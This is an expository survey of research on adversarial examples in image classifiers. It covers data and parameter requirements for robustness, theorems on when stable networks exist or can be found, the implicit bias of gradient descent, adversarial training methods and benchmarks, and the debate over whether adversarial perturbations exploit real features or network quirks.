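The √d growth isn't universal. In a second model, each coordinate is +1 or −1 and agrees with a fixed pattern for its class slightly more than half the time. Linear classifiers again need about √d examples, up to a logarithmic factor, at perturbation sizes they can withstand. But a classifier that first rounds each coordinate to the nearer of +1 and −1 erases every perturbation smaller than 1, so one example is enough for robust accuracy as well. On MNIST, where the digits are nearly black and white, Schmidt and colleagues found that a fixed rounding layer greatly reduced the number of training images needed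 for robust accuracy. The layer made no significant difference on CIFAR-10.

Their other experiments suggest that robustness does require more data. On CIFAR-10, an adversarially trained network fitted the training set completely, even under attack. On test images, its accuracy was about 87% without an attack and 47% with one, the best published robust accuracy at the time. On SVHN, which has more than 600,000 training images, ordinary accuracy levelled off with far fewer images than robust accuracy did. These results hold for particular networks and training methods, so unlike the theorem for Gaussian clouds, they don't establish a minimum amount of data that every learner needs.

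According to *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022), other researchers later extended the √d result from the ℓ∞ norm to a family of norms. The extra examples may not all need labels. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data*, Zhai, Cai and colleagues (2019) split the expected error under attack into one part for wrong predictions and another for unstable ones. Measuring instability requires no labels, so a learner can reduce it with unlabelled images. They report that this improved robust accuracy on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

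More data doesn't always bring robust and ordinary training closer together, however. In *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap*, Chen, Min and colleagues (2020) compare the errors of adversarially and ordinarily trained classifiers on unaltered test examples. They prove that in both of the models above, the difference can grow with more data before it eventually shrinks.

### Balls around the training examples

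Adversarial training tries to make the classifier correct everywhere in a ball of radius ε around each training example. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018), in *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, ask how much this protects other members of the same class. They assume that each class lies on a k-dimensional surface in d-dimensional space. A robust classifier must then be correct throughout the tube of points within ε of that surface.

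The simplest surface is a straight line segment. If examples lie along it at intervals of 2ε, their balls just touch and cover the whole segment. But the share of the tube that the balls cover falls quickly as the dimension of the surrounding space increases.

| Dimension of the space | Share of the tube inside the balls |
|---|---|
| 2 | 79% |
| 3 | 67% |
| 100 | 12.5% |
| 3,072 | 2.3% |

In high dimensions, nearly all of the tube's volume lies close to its outer surface, where each ball has narrowed almost to a point. A classifier could therefore be correct on every ball and wrong almost everywhere else in the tube. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell prove that for any fixed number of examples on a k-dimensional surface, the share of the tube that the balls cover goes to zero as d − k grows.

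Khoury and Hadfield-Menell also compare learners on two parallel flat k-dimensional sheets that are 2 apart, each containing one class. The nearest-neighbour classifier gives each input the label of the closest training example. An input just above the lower sheet is almost 2 away from the upper one, so it gets the right label if any example on the lower sheet is closer than that. A learner that is correct only within distance 1 of each example, the largest radius at which balls around examples of opposite classes don't overlap, needs examples about twice as close. Halving the distance in each of k directions multiplies the number of examples by up to 2^k. They prove that the factor is always at least 2^(k/2), or 1,024 for k = 20.

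The theorem shows that robustness near the training images does not guarantee robustness near new ones. The ball-based learner in the proof may do anything outside the balls, whereas a trained network usually extends its labels some way beyond them. Experiments have to measure how far a particular network extends its labels correctly. On CIFAR-10, the gap between training and test accuracy under attack suggests that it is often not far enough.

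### How many parameters a smooth fit needs

Even if a smooth function fits the training labels, a given network may have too few parameters (weights and other adjustable values) to represent it. In their law of robustness, Bubeck and Sellke prove that if a network with p parameters fits n noisy examples in d dimensions too closely, its Lipschitz constant is probably at least of order √(nd/p). With about n parameters, the constant is at least of order √d. A constant that doesn't grow with the dimension requires at least about nd parameters.

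The main idea of the proof needs only a simplified case, in which the labels are random coin flips:

1. Choose one function with Lipschitz constant L before looking at the data. If the inputs satisfy isoperimetry, either the inputs where it equals +1 or those where it equals −1 have a probability of at most about exp(−d/L²).
2. If both labels are common, the function therefore fits all n examples with a probability of at most about exp(−nd/L²).
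3. With N such functions to choose from, the probability that at least one fits is at most N·exp(−nd/L²). It is tiny unless log N is at least about nd/L².
4. Networks with p parameters of limited size and precision correspond to a log N of about p, apart from logarithmic factors. So p must be at least about nd/L².

Bubeck and Sellke also show that about nd parameters can be enough to fit the training labels with a moderate Lipschitz constant. For inputs spread uniformly over a sphere, they put a smooth bump around each training example, with its height set by the label. Storing the positions and labels of all the examples takes n(d + 1) numbers. Like Guan's narrower spikes, this function gives no information about the labels of inputs outside the bumps.

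The theorem requires label noise, meaning the inputs don't fully determine the labels. The network must also fit the training labels more closely than a perfect predictor could, given the noise. Without noise, a small class of functions might happen to contain a smooth one that is always correct, so no lower bound on the class's size could hold. Bubeck and Sellke point out that stopping training when the error reaches the noise level could avoid the bound altogether. They also show that training a large network and then compressing it into a small one gets around the bound only by a factor logarithmic in the original network's size.

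Their proof also assumes a limit on the size of the weights, and they show that some limit is necessary for networks with three or more layers. *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights* (2026) concerns two-layer networks without this limit, the case for which researchers originally conjectured the law.

Bubeck and Sellke apply the law to MNIST in a comparison they call highly speculative. The 60,000 training digits have 784 pixels each, so nd is about 47 million. Replacing the pixel count with an effective dimension of 15 to 150 lowers the product to between about one million and ten million. In earlier experiments by other researchers, robust accuracy jumped from about 10% to about 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached 95% at about three million. This is closer to nd than to n, but the range of effective dimensions is wide enough to fit many outcomes.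 For ImageNet, they estimate 10 to 100 billion parameters, while the robust networks of 2021 had 0.1 to 1 billion.

### From steep scores to small margins

The law of robustness concerns functions that must output particular numbers, such as −1 and +1. Because a classifier's scores can be rescaled freely, von Berg and colleagues replace the Lipschitz constant with class stability, the expected ℓ2 margin of an input drawn from the data distribution. For a classifier on a line with a threshold at 0.5 and inputs spread uniformly from 0 to 1, the class stability is 0.25. The definition also covers classifiers with discontinuous scores, and it does not depend on whether predictions are correct.

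Their theorem assumes a finite collection of classifiers and defines p as the logarithm of their number, which for networks is roughly the number of parameters. Let η be a positive error rate, and suppose that even the best classifier in the collection has a true error rate R of at least η. If p is at least n and n is large enough, then with high probability every classifier whose training error is at most R − η has a class stability below the larger of

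(3K/η) · √(cp/(nd)) and √((8c/d) · log(6K/η)).

Here c is the isoperimetry constant of the inputs, which is smaller for more concentrated distributions, and K is the same constant for all datasets and networks.

The proof uses the signed distance to the boundary, which is positive for one predicted class and negative for the other. As a function of the input, this distance has Lipschitz constant 1, so the argument of Bubeck and Sellke applies to it. It follows that classifiers with a large average margin fit random labels poorly, so the training error of every such classifier must be close to its true error. Since the true error is at least R, any classifier with a training error as low as R − η must have a smaller average margin.

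Class stability isn't enough when there are infinitely many classifiers. Von Berg and colleagues give the example of the score w·tanh(x), which has the same sign as x if w is positive and the opposite sign if w is negative. Changing w from 0.0005 to −0.0005 reverses nearly every label, but the boundary stays at 0. They therefore prove a similar bound for the average score gap divided by the Lipschitz constant, a ratio that is never larger than the class stability.

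CIFAR-10 has n = 50,000 training images with d = 3,072 values each, so nd is about 154 million. The factor √(p/(nd)) then takes these values:

| Parameters p | Parameters per training image | √(p/(nd)) |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 1 | 0.018 |
| 1 million | 20 | 0.081 |
| 36 million | 720 | 0.48 |
| 154 million | 3,072 | 1 |

If a network has one parameter per image, the bound on its average margin is 0.018 times the bound for 154 million parameters. That ratio is reliable, but the margins are unknown because nobody has supplied values for K and c. If both were 1 and η were 0.1, the ratio would be multiplied by 30, giving a bound of 0.54 for 50,000 parameters and 2.4 for a million. Inputs with c near 1 typically have a norm of about 1, so a bound of 2.4 would permit margins larger than the norm of a typical image. The theorem describes how the bound grows with p, and nd is not a threshold above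 which a network becomes robust.

### How much the assumptions carry

On a single isoperimetric cloud, a classifier with a large average margin gives almost every input the same label, however many parameters it has. With c = 1, d = 3,072 and an average margin of 0.2, the inequality used in the proof implies that the signed distance to the boundary is almost always close to one value, so fewer than one input in a million would get the less common label. A useful classifier with such a margin is possible only if the classes form separate clouds. Von Berg and colleagues note that their framework extends to mixtures of clouds, but it is unknown whether photographs of dogs, for example, form one isoperimetric cloud or several.

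Experiments with networks trained on artificial Gaussian data tested the role of concentration. When the data were concentrated, margins grew with network width and then levelled off. When the data were more spread out, this pattern disappeared and the widest networks became less stable.

Another difficulty is that the theorem assumes even the best classifier in the collection has an error rate of at least η. Those errors could arise because some labels are wrong or because the networks are too limited. But a large enough collection might include a network that labels photographs almost perfectly, and η would then have to be almost zero. The bound contains 1/η, so lowering η from 10% to 1% makes it ten times weaker. If the best classifier makes no errors, the theorem does not apply.

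Von Berg and colleagues also measured how margins change with the size of real networks. They trained fully connected networks with four or eight hidden layers, each 128 to 2,048 units wide, until they reached at least 99% training accuracy on MNIST or CIFAR-10. They also trained convolutional networks on CIFAR-10. They estimated each test image's margin with several gradient-based attacks at ℓ2 radii from 0.01 to 2.0. On CIFAR-10, the average margin increased with width and then levelled off. Test accuracy followed a similar curve, but common measures of weight size did not.

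The margins of eight-layer networks on MNIST also increased with width when von Berg and colleagues trained every network for seven passes through the data. They had first trained each network only until it reached 99% accuracy, which took narrow networks up to seven passes and the widest two. Margins keep growing after a network has learned the correct labels, so the longer training enlarged the narrow networks' margins, and margins shrank as the width increased from its smallest values.

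These measurements are compatible with the law but test it only weakly. Attacks can overestimate an image's margin, while an image that resisted every attack counts as having a margin of 2.0, which may be too low, so the average is neither an upper nor a lower bound on class stability, although attacks succeeded on more than 90% of images. The largest fully connected network for CIFAR-10 has about 36 million parameters, less than a quarter of nd, and its test accuracy was only around 50%. Most importantly, the theorem sets a ceiling on margins, and margins that rise with network size could lie far below it.

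The ceiling also gives no reason to expect that a network with nd parameters will be stable. Guan's spikes show that extra units can instead produce a boundary right next to the training examples. Von Berg and colleagues cite a proof that having enough parameters is sufficient for stability in one special regime of training for regression, and a different model for which it isn't. They leave open whether gradient descent tends to find the more stable classifiers among the many that fit the data.

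## If a stable network exists, why does training not find it?

Many different networks fit the same training labels, and some of them are stable if the classes are well separated. Before training, someone fixes the network's size and chooses a loss, which gradient descent then lowers by adjusting the weights. The size, the loss and gradient descent can each result in an unstable network, even when a stable one exists.

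### A faint cue

Bastounis, Hansen and Vlačić (2021), in *The Mathematics of Adversarial Attacks in AI*, construct problems in which every accurate network of a given size is unstable, although a larger network is both accurate and stable. The inputs are points with two or more coordinates, each between 0 and 1. The correct label depends only on the first coordinate, x₁. For a fixed number a between 1/2 and 1, the label is 1 if a/x₁, rounded up, is odd and 0 if it is even. This divides the inputs into stripes that get narrower towards x₁ = 0.

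Each stripe contains one possible example. Its second coordinate is a small number δ if the label is 1 and 0 if the label is 0, and any further coordinates are 0. With a = 1, the widest four stripes look like this:

| Stripe (range of x₁) | x₁ of the example | x₂ of the example | Correct label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 to 1 | 0.667 | 0 | 0 |
| 1/3 to 1/2 | 0.400 | δ | 1 |
| 1/4 to 1/3 | 0.286 | 0 | 0 |
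| 1/5 to 1/4 | 0.222 | δ | 1 |

A tiny network that computes x₂/δ gives the correct label for every training and test example. But subtracting δ from x₂ changes its output from 1 to 0, while the correct label stays 1. We can make δ as small as we like, so an arbitrarily small perturbation can make the network wrong.

A network of the same size can't avoid this by ignoring the cue. Once the perturbation has erased the cue, the examples lie on a line and their labels alternate. Along a line, a ReLU network's score is made of straight pieces, each of which crosses the threshold at most once. The number of pieces is at most P = (N₁ + 1)(N₂ + 1)…, where N₁, N₂, … are the numbers of units in the hidden layers. With one hidden layer of 10 units, the label can therefore change at most 11 times, so if 1,000 examples alternate along the line, the network gets at least 494 of them wrong.

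The theorem needs a sample large enough to reach many stripes. Suppose there are r training examples and s test examples, and let C be a constant. The condition is

r + s ≥ C · max{1/p³, (qP)^(3/2)}.

Then, with probability greater than 1 − p, some network of the given size has zero training loss and labels every training and test example correctly. Yet for every network of that size, there is a single perturbation, smaller than any ε fixed in advance, that leaves it wrong on at least q examples. The perturbation erases the cue in x₂ and may shift x₁ very slightly, so it changes at most two coordinates. This includes inaccurate networks, such as one that always answers 0, which are wrong on many examples even without the perturbation.

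The stable network ignores x₂ and reproduces the stripes, with a bump in its score for every stripe labelled 1. In the proof, its number of hidden units grows with the square of the sample size. Bastounis, Hansen and Vlačić therefore conclude that a stable network's size must vary with the data.

The network is stable only in a limited sense. It keeps its labels when the cue is erased, but its guaranteed radius against perturbations in every direction shrinks with the fourth power of the sample size, because larger samples include examples from narrower stripes. With the constants in the proof, the theorem requires at least 11 million examples even for the smallest network, and the guaranteed radius is then below 10⁻⁵⁰. No accurate classifier can have a large radius in the narrowest stripes, since the correct label changes nearby.

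Bastounis, Hansen and Vlačić also infer that more training data cannot remove the instability, which is true if the network's size stays fixed while the data grow. In practice, networks are usually very large for their datasets. A fully connected network with four hidden layers of 128 units has a P of about 277 million, so the condition requires at least 4.6 trillion examples before we multiply by C, while CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images. The theorem rules out a single network size that works for every amount of data, but it doesn't explain why a large network trained on CIFAR-10 is fragile.

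### Networks that no algorithm can find

Even if a suitable network of the given size exists, an algorithm still has to find it. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so Bastounis, Hansen and Vlačić allow an algorithm to read each training input to any chosen accuracy, but never exactly. They prove that for any network size, any randomised algorithm and any probability p below 1/2, there are training sets for which a network with the lowest possible loss exists, but the algorithm has a probability greater than p of failing to compute that network's outputs. No algorithm can therefore guarantee success on all such sets with probability above 1/2. The failures are large, with errors that can be close to 1/4 for labels of 0 and 1.

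In the striped examples, some network of the given size fits every label if δ is positive, however small, but none does if δ is exactly 0 and there are enough examples. When δ is 0, an algorithm that has read only finitely many of its digits can't rule out a tiny positive value. The difficulty comes from this limit, not from gradient descent getting stuck in a poor local minimum.

Boche, Fojtik and colleagues (2025) prove a related limit in *Computability of Classification and Deep Learning*. For every learning algorithm and every sample size, there is a network whose function the algorithm cannot recover exactly from any sample of that size. But they also show that if the training data come from a network of the chosen size and we accept a small error on them, an algorithm can go through candidate networks until it finds one that fits, although this search would be far too slow in practice.

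The computability limits also disappear when inputs and weights can take only finitely many values, as they do on real computers. Boche and colleagues caution that no algorithm can decide in general which rounded values faithfully represent the original problem. But photographs are already stored as whole-number grey levels, so non-computability is unlikely to explain why image classifiers are fragile.

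### Stable and unstable twins

The striped problem depends on the network being too small. *The Boundaries of Verifiable Accuracy, Robustness, and Generalisation in Deep Learning* (Bastounis, Gorban and colleagues, 2023) gives a problem in which stable and unstable networks have the same size. One class lies at the corners of a d-dimensional cube, where every coordinate is ±1/√d. The other class lies on the sphere through those corners, outside a second cube larger by a factor of 1 + ε. Each class has probability one half.

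One network outputs "1" on the smaller cube and "0" everywhere else. It makes no errors on the training or test data, but every example of class 1 is a corner of the cube and so lies on the decision boundary. A small random perturbation keeps such an example inside the cube only if it moves every coordinate inwards, which happens with probability 1/2^d. Another network outputs "1" on the same cube enlarged by a factor of 1 + ε/2. It also makes no errors, and no perturbation with an ℓ2 norm below ε/(2√d) changes its label for any example.

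The unstable network is unstable on at least (1/2 − q)M of the M training and test examples in total, with probability at least 1 − exp(−2q²M). For M = 1,000 and q = 0.1, the chance of fewer than 400 unstable points is at most e^(−20), or about two in a billion. In 20 dimensions, a single random perturbation changes the labels of 400 such points at once with probability at least 99.96%.

The twins have identical weights and differ only in their biases, the constants added inside each unit. We can make this difference as small as we like by scaling down all the weights and biases together. In a ReLU network, however, the two sets of biases always differ by a factor of 1 + ε/2, so their closeness is partly an effect of scale. Keeping the weights small does not prevent instability, since the unstable network can also have arbitrarily small weights.

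Bastounis, Gorban and colleagues prove their theorem for a loss that compares only the final labels. Both twins have zero loss, so they conclude that training methods based on such a loss may be unable to distinguish stable solutions from unstable ones. Ordinary training also uses the scores. At the corners, the unstable network's score is exactly at the threshold, so adding a small constant to the output would lower the usual logistic loss and move the boundary away from the corners. The theorem therefore doesn't establish which network ordinary training would reach.

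Real image classifiers also fail differently from the unstable network. Almost any random perturbation reveals that network's instability, but Sutton and colleagues found that random noise twice as large as a successful attack almost never changed a CIFAR-10 label.

In the last part of the theorem, we move k of the 2^d corners outwards until they lie on the stable network's boundary. With d = 20 and k = 1,000, about one new input in 2,100 falls on a moved corner. A sample of 1,000 examples has a 62% chance of containing no moved corners. In that case, every example passes a stability check and every certificate is correct, but the network is still unstable on some future inputs. If we moved all the corners, the stable network would fail just as the unstable one did.

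Bastounis, Gorban and colleagues argue that reducing this risk requires certifying the network on a number of examples that grows exponentially with d. But we need that many only to rule out exponentially rare failures. If 1,000 fresh test inputs all pass, we can be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.3% of inputs from the same distribution are unstable.

### When a stable network is sure to exist

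*Do stable neural networks exist for classification problems?* (Liu and Hansen, 2025) proves that stable networks exist for a very wide range of label functions. Liu and Hansen's class stability adds up the distance to the decision boundary over the whole input space, whereas von Berg and colleagues' measure of the same name averages that distance over the data.

Liu and Hansen illustrate the idea with functions on the interval from −1 to 1. A function that changes label only at 0 has a class stability of 0.5, counting the endpoints as boundaries. Reversing its label at just two points, −0.5 and 0.5, lowers this to 0.25. Reversing its label at every irrational number lowers it to 0. The Lipschitz constant is infinite for all three functions, so it cannot distinguish them. Liu and Hansen also define a version of class stability that ignores sets of zero volume, which gives 0.5 in all three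 cases.

They prove two theorems for bounded, closed sets of inputs:

- For any distance ε > 0, a network with one hidden layer can give the correct label at every input that is more than ε from the true decision boundary. A deep network can do the same with a width of only d + q + 2, where q is the number of classes.
- A network can have a class stability at most ε₁ below that of the true label function, while making errors only on a set with a volume of less than ε₂. It can also be correct on any finite list of inputs chosen in advance, provided none is on the boundary. This theorem uses the version that ignores zero-volume sets.

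Neither theorem limits how large the network may have to be. In the striped problem, a network could ignore the narrowest stripes because their total volume is tiny, even though examples keep falling in them. Volume is also a poor measure of how much errors matter for photographs, because almost all possible images look like static. Liu and Hansen leave open whether an algorithm can compute these networks.

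Barati, Safabakhsh and Rahmati (2023), in *On Continuity of Robust and Accurate Classifiers*, doubt that a single continuous score can always represent a robust and accurate classifier. Their theorem concerns inputs with complex-number coordinates and boundaries described by complex analytic functions, so it doesn't rule out such a score for two classes of ordinary images. The distance to one class minus the distance to the other is a continuous score, and if every input belongs to a class, this score is zero exactly on the boundary between them.

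Barati and colleagues also report that two networks trained on separate parts of a dataset were more accurate than one network trained on both parts. Continuity might explain this, but dividing the task also gives each network an easier problem.

### What gradient descent prefers

The theorems so far do not analyse gradient descent. Once a network labels every training example correctly, gradient descent on the logistic loss keeps increasing the score gaps. Under suitable conditions, it tends towards networks whose smallest score gap is large relative to the size of their weights. This is an example of implicit bias, which means that training favours some solutions over others even though the loss has no explicit term for doing so. Here the bias is towards large score gaps rather than large margins.

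*Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir, 2022) proves that this bias can produce fragile networks even when robust ones fit the same data. The proof covers ReLU networks with one hidden layer, trained by gradient descent with infinitely small steps. It assumes that training has already reached a low loss, that both classes are reasonably common, and that the training inputs are nearly perpendicular to each other.

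A simple case shows why training does not find robust networks. Take 100 perpendicular inputs in 10,000 dimensions, each with an ℓ2 norm of 100, and put half of them in each class. Any two inputs are about 141 apart. One possible network has a hidden unit for each example, which responds only to inputs near that example. Another has one hidden unit per class, with weights proportional to the sum of that class's examples.

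| | One unit per example | One unit per class |
|---|---|---|
| Scores on the two classes of training examples | +1 and −1 | +1 and −1 |
| Smallest possible sum of squared weights and biases | about 200 | about 0.28 |
| Distance from a training example to the boundary | 50 | 10 |

Both networks have the same score gap, but the one with a unit per class needs much smaller weights. Gradient descent is biased towards smaller weights, so it favours this network, although its boundary is five times closer to the examples. To reach the boundary from a training example, we subtract 1% of every training input in that example's class and add 1% of every training input in the other class. The same perturbation works for all the examples in a class.

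More generally, if n training inputs have norm √d, Vardi and colleagues prove that a perturbation of order √(d/n) is enough to fool the networks that gradient descent tends towards. Other networks exist that withstand perturbations of order √d. The gap grows with n, as long as the inputs remain nearly perpendicular.

That assumption is restrictive. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so at most 3,072 inputs of that size can be mutually perpendicular, far fewer than the 50,000 training images. In *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias*, Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023) relax the assumption by letting the data form clusters whose centres are nearly uncorrelated, so that each cluster can contain many examples. They prove that gradient descent then finds networks that label new inputs well, even with far more weights than training examples. These networks are still fragile, although robust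 ones exist. Both papers cover only networks with a single hidden layer, so neither establishes which solutions gradient descent tends to find in deep networks trained on photographs.

### Do constructed problems tell us about photographs?

All these theorems use data designed for the proof. They still refute the claim that fixed-size training always yields a stable and accurate network whenever one exists, because a single counterexample is enough. But a counterexample doesn't show how common the problem is. Bastounis, Hansen and Vlačić emphasise that their result covers uncountably many label functions and distributions, but in their proof these all come from varying two numbers, one that positions the stripes and one that positions the examples within them.

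The separation measured by Yang and colleagues suggests that photographs are much less difficult than stripes that keep getting narrower, and nothing in their data resembles such stripes. The faint cue is more realistic because real images may also contain predictive patterns that tiny perturbations can erase.

The work on gradient descent is less open to the objection. It uses simple data, but does not place them on a boundary or add a cue. The fragility comes from a bias that ordinary training also has, at least in shallow networks. If a similar bias makes image classifiers fragile, changing what training favors should make them more robust.

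### Training on the worst nearby input

Adversarial training changes the objective directly. Ordinary training minimises the average loss on the training examples. Adversarial training minimises the average of the worst loss near each example:

min over weights w of the average over (x, y) of [ max over ‖z‖ ≤ ε of loss(f_w(x + z), y) ].

Here x is a training input, y its correct label, z a perturbation and f_w the network with weights w. This objective can distinguish the two networks in the table above. At an ℓ2 radius of 20, the worst score for a positive example is +0.6 with one unit per example and −1 with one unit per class, so the network with one unit per class has a much larger loss. The objective cannot help with the striped problem, because no network of the given size is both accurate and stable on it.

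Computing the inner maximum exactly is usually too hard, so training relies on a search. Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, describes the standard method, projected gradient descent, for the ℓ∞ norm:

1. Start from a random image within ε of the original.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels.
3. Change every pixel by a small step α in the direction of the gradient's sign.
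4. If a pixel is now more than ε from its original value or outside the permitted range, move it back to the nearest allowed value.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4.

Durgule used 20 repetitions with α = ε/4 on small pictures of clothing. Each repetition needs a gradient calculation, and updating the weights needs another, so training takes about 21 times as much computation per example as ordinary training. The search can also miss the worst perturbation, in which case training minimises a loss that is lower than the worst loss. Certified training avoids this by minimising a proven upper bound on the worst loss.

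A single large step takes much less computation but can fail completely. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) compares N-FGSM, a one-step method that adds random noise before the step, with a ten-step search on CIFAR-100. The table gives the accuracy of the trained networks under a strong attack at four increasing radii.

| Training method | Smallest radius | Second radius | Third radius | Largest radius |
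|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step (N-FGSM) | 22.7% | 14.6% | 10.3% | 0.0% |
| Ten steps | 23.8% | 15.6% | 10.9% | 4.1% |

The one-step method is almost as good until it collapses. In this collapse, called catastrophic overfitting, the network learns to resist the single step used in training but remains vulnerable to stronger searches. A test that used only that step could miss the failure.

Networks trained with longer searches can also overfit. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes a network trained on CIFAR-10 with a ten-step search. The network's robust accuracy on test images rose sharply after epoch 100 (an epoch is one pass through the data), when the training schedule first reduced the size of the weight updates, then fell substantially as training continued. Stopping near the peak would have given a more robust network.

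A weak attack makes a network look robust, so comparisons need a common test. The public leaderboard RobustBench uses AutoAttack, a combination of four attacks that needs no tuning for each network. A network's accuracy under AutoAttack is still an upper bound on its robust accuracy.

In 2018, Schmidt and colleagues measured 47% accuracy for the best network of the time on CIFAR-10 under attack at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255. Bartoldson and colleagues (2024) reported about 74% at the same radius, although with a different attack, AutoAttack. Progress seems to have slowed since then. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still lists their network in first place, and the 98 networks that *VanillaBench* (2026) takes from the leaderboard for this dataset and radius all date from 2018 to 2024.

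Adversarial training has made networks much more robust, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that accurate image classifiers must be fragile. But their robust accuracy is still far below the 100% that the distances between classes seem to allow. Bartoldson and colleagues project that it would level off near 90% with larger networks and more data. According to *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025), this limit is partly due to attacked images that no longer clearly show their original class and fool people too.

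## What in the input are fragile networks responding to?

Adversarial training usually makes networks less accurate on unaltered images. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (Crawford, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) reports CIFAR-10 accuracies of 94.1% for an ordinary network and 87.8% for an adversarially trained one. The drop suggests that ordinary networks rely partly on patterns that help classify images but that small perturbations can erase or imitate.

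### Learning from wrong labels

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, tested whether such patterns exist. They define a feature as any function that gives each input a number, such as how furry an image looks. With two classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature f is useful if the average of y·f(x) is positive. A useful feature is non-robust if this average falls below zero when an attacker makes the worst possible small change to each input.

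Their main experiment has five steps:

1. Train an ordinary network on the original training images.
2. For each training image, pick a target class and compute a small perturbation that makes the network assign that class.
3. Replace the image's label with the target class. A dog might now have the label "cat", which looks like a plain mistake to a person.
4. Train a new network from scratch on only the altered images and their new labels.
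5. Test the new network on unaltered images with correct labels.

One version used random targets. The other used a fixed rule, so that all dogs, for example, got the same wrong label.

| Training set | Test accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Test accuracy, Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, fixed targets | 43.7% | 64.4% |

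Guessing would give 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10. With random targets, what a person sees in an image barely predicts its new label, so the new network must have learned from the perturbations. If these had exploited only quirks of the first network, learning them would not have helped with unaltered images. Ilyas and colleagues infer that the perturbations contain patterns that also occur in real images of the target class. The fixed rule is a harder test, because a network that learned to call every dog a cat would get the test dogs wrong. The new network still did far better than chance under this rule.

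They also tried to remove the non-robust features from the data. For each training image, they started from an unrelated image and adjusted its pixels until it produced nearly the same values as the training image in the last hidden layer of an adversarially trained network. Ordinary training on these "robustified" images produced a network with substantial robust accuracy on the original test set. When they used an ordinary network to make the images, the network trained on them was accurate but had almost no robustness.

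Non-robust features would also explain why adversarial examples often transfer, meaning that an image altered to fool one network also fools another. Two networks trained on similar data would learn many of the same patterns. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the altered images with fixed targets. The first network's adversarial examples most often fooled the designs that learned most from these images.

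### Many weak cues

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) gives a model in which the most accurate classifier relies on non-robust features. Each input has one strong feature, which equals the label (+1 or −1) with probability 0.95 and the opposite label otherwise. It also has d weak features, each equal to η times the label plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation 1.

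With d = 10,000 weak cues and η = 0.03, a single cue has the correct sign only about 51% of the time. But the average of all the cues has a mean of 0.03 times the label and a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign is correct 99.9% of the time. An attacker who shifts every cue by 0.06 against the label reduces this to 0.1%. Many tiny changes add up, as in the linear argument, but here even a learner with unlimited data would give weight to every weak cue.

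No other classifier escapes the problem. Tsipras and colleagues prove that any classifier with an accuracy of at least 99% has a robust accuracy of at most 19% when the attacker can shift each cue by 2η. The argument runs as follows:

- In 5% of ordinary inputs the strong cue is wrong and conflicts with the weak ones. A classifier that errs on at most 1% of inputs can side with the strong cue in at most a fifth of these conflicts.
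- The attack makes the weak cues look exactly as if they came from the other class. The conflict now appears in 95% of inputs, and the strong cue is right in all of them. The classifier sides with it in at most a fifth, which gives 19%.
- In the remaining 5%, all the cues now point to the wrong class. A classifier could get these right only by contradicting every cue, which would cost it more accuracy on ordinary inputs than it gained under attack.

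A classifier that uses only the strong cue is 95% accurate with or without the attack. More data cannot remove this trade-off between accuracy and robustness, unlike the shortage of examples that Schmidt and colleagues analysed.

The theorem doesn't show that the same choice is necessary for photographs, because the usual perturbation radii are small compared with the distances between real classes. A network may still rely on weak cues when it doesn't have to. Ilyas and colleagues describe a similar problem that has a perfectly accurate and robust solution, yet ordinary training finds an accurate classifier that isn't robust.

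Tsipras and colleagues also tested linear classifiers on MNIST. Ordinary training gave weight even to features weakly correlated with the label, while adversarial training gave none to features below a certain correlation. Ordinary training on only the well-correlated features also produced a robust classifier. As they added more features, accuracy rose and robustness fell.

### Perturbations that teach nothing

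Not every adversarial example contains a useful pattern. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, searched for perturbations that would fool one network while ten others, trained the same way from different random starting weights, still gave the correct label. He then repeated the relabelling experiment with fixed targets on CIFAR-10, using an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255.

| | Ordinary attack | Nakkiran's attack |
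|---|---|---|
| Success on the attacked network | 99.6% | 98.6% |
| Success of the same images on a newly trained network | 52.1% | 0.8% |
| Test accuracy after training on the relabelled images | 23.7% | 2.5% |

His perturbations fooled the attacked network almost every time, but a new network learned nothing useful from them. Instead, it learned to match the images' visible content to the wrong labels, and it gave 75.9% of unaltered test images the label that the fixed rule assigned to their class.

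Nakkiran also built a problem with no faint cues. Each image is all black or all white, with slight pixel noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. With pixel values from −1 to +1, a linear classifier can tell black from white even if every pixel changes by 0.9. A deep network trained until it fitted 99.9% of 10,000 labels, including the wrong ones, changed its answer on almost every test image when the pixels changed by 0.01. The network was robust after one pass through the data, so the fragility came from fitting the wrong labels.

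Ilyas and colleagues replied that they had claimed only that some adversarial examples, not all, come from useful features, and that repairing quirks in networks will therefore not be enough.

The frequency of each type depends on the size of the perturbation. Crawford and colleagues measured this by training four more networks with the same design as the attacked one but different random starting weights. They averaged the four networks' output probabilities and measured how far the average moved from the original image to the adversarial one, using the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is 0 for identical probabilities. They then divided by the typical distance between unaltered images of the same two classes. A result near 1 means the perturbation changed the other networks' outputs about as much as a real change of class would. A result near 0 means it affected only the attacked network,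 and they call such an example an adversarial bug.

The table gives the share of successful adversarial examples on CIFAR-10 with a result below 0.1. Sharpness-aware training minimises the worst loss under small changes to the weights, whereas adversarial training changes the inputs.

| ℓ∞ radius | Ordinary training | Sharpness-aware training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 64.3% | 27.8% | – |
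| 3/255 | 39.6% | 16.2% | – |
| 5/255 | 14.5% | 3.8% | 42.8% |
| 8/255 | 0.2% | 0.2% | 36.6% |
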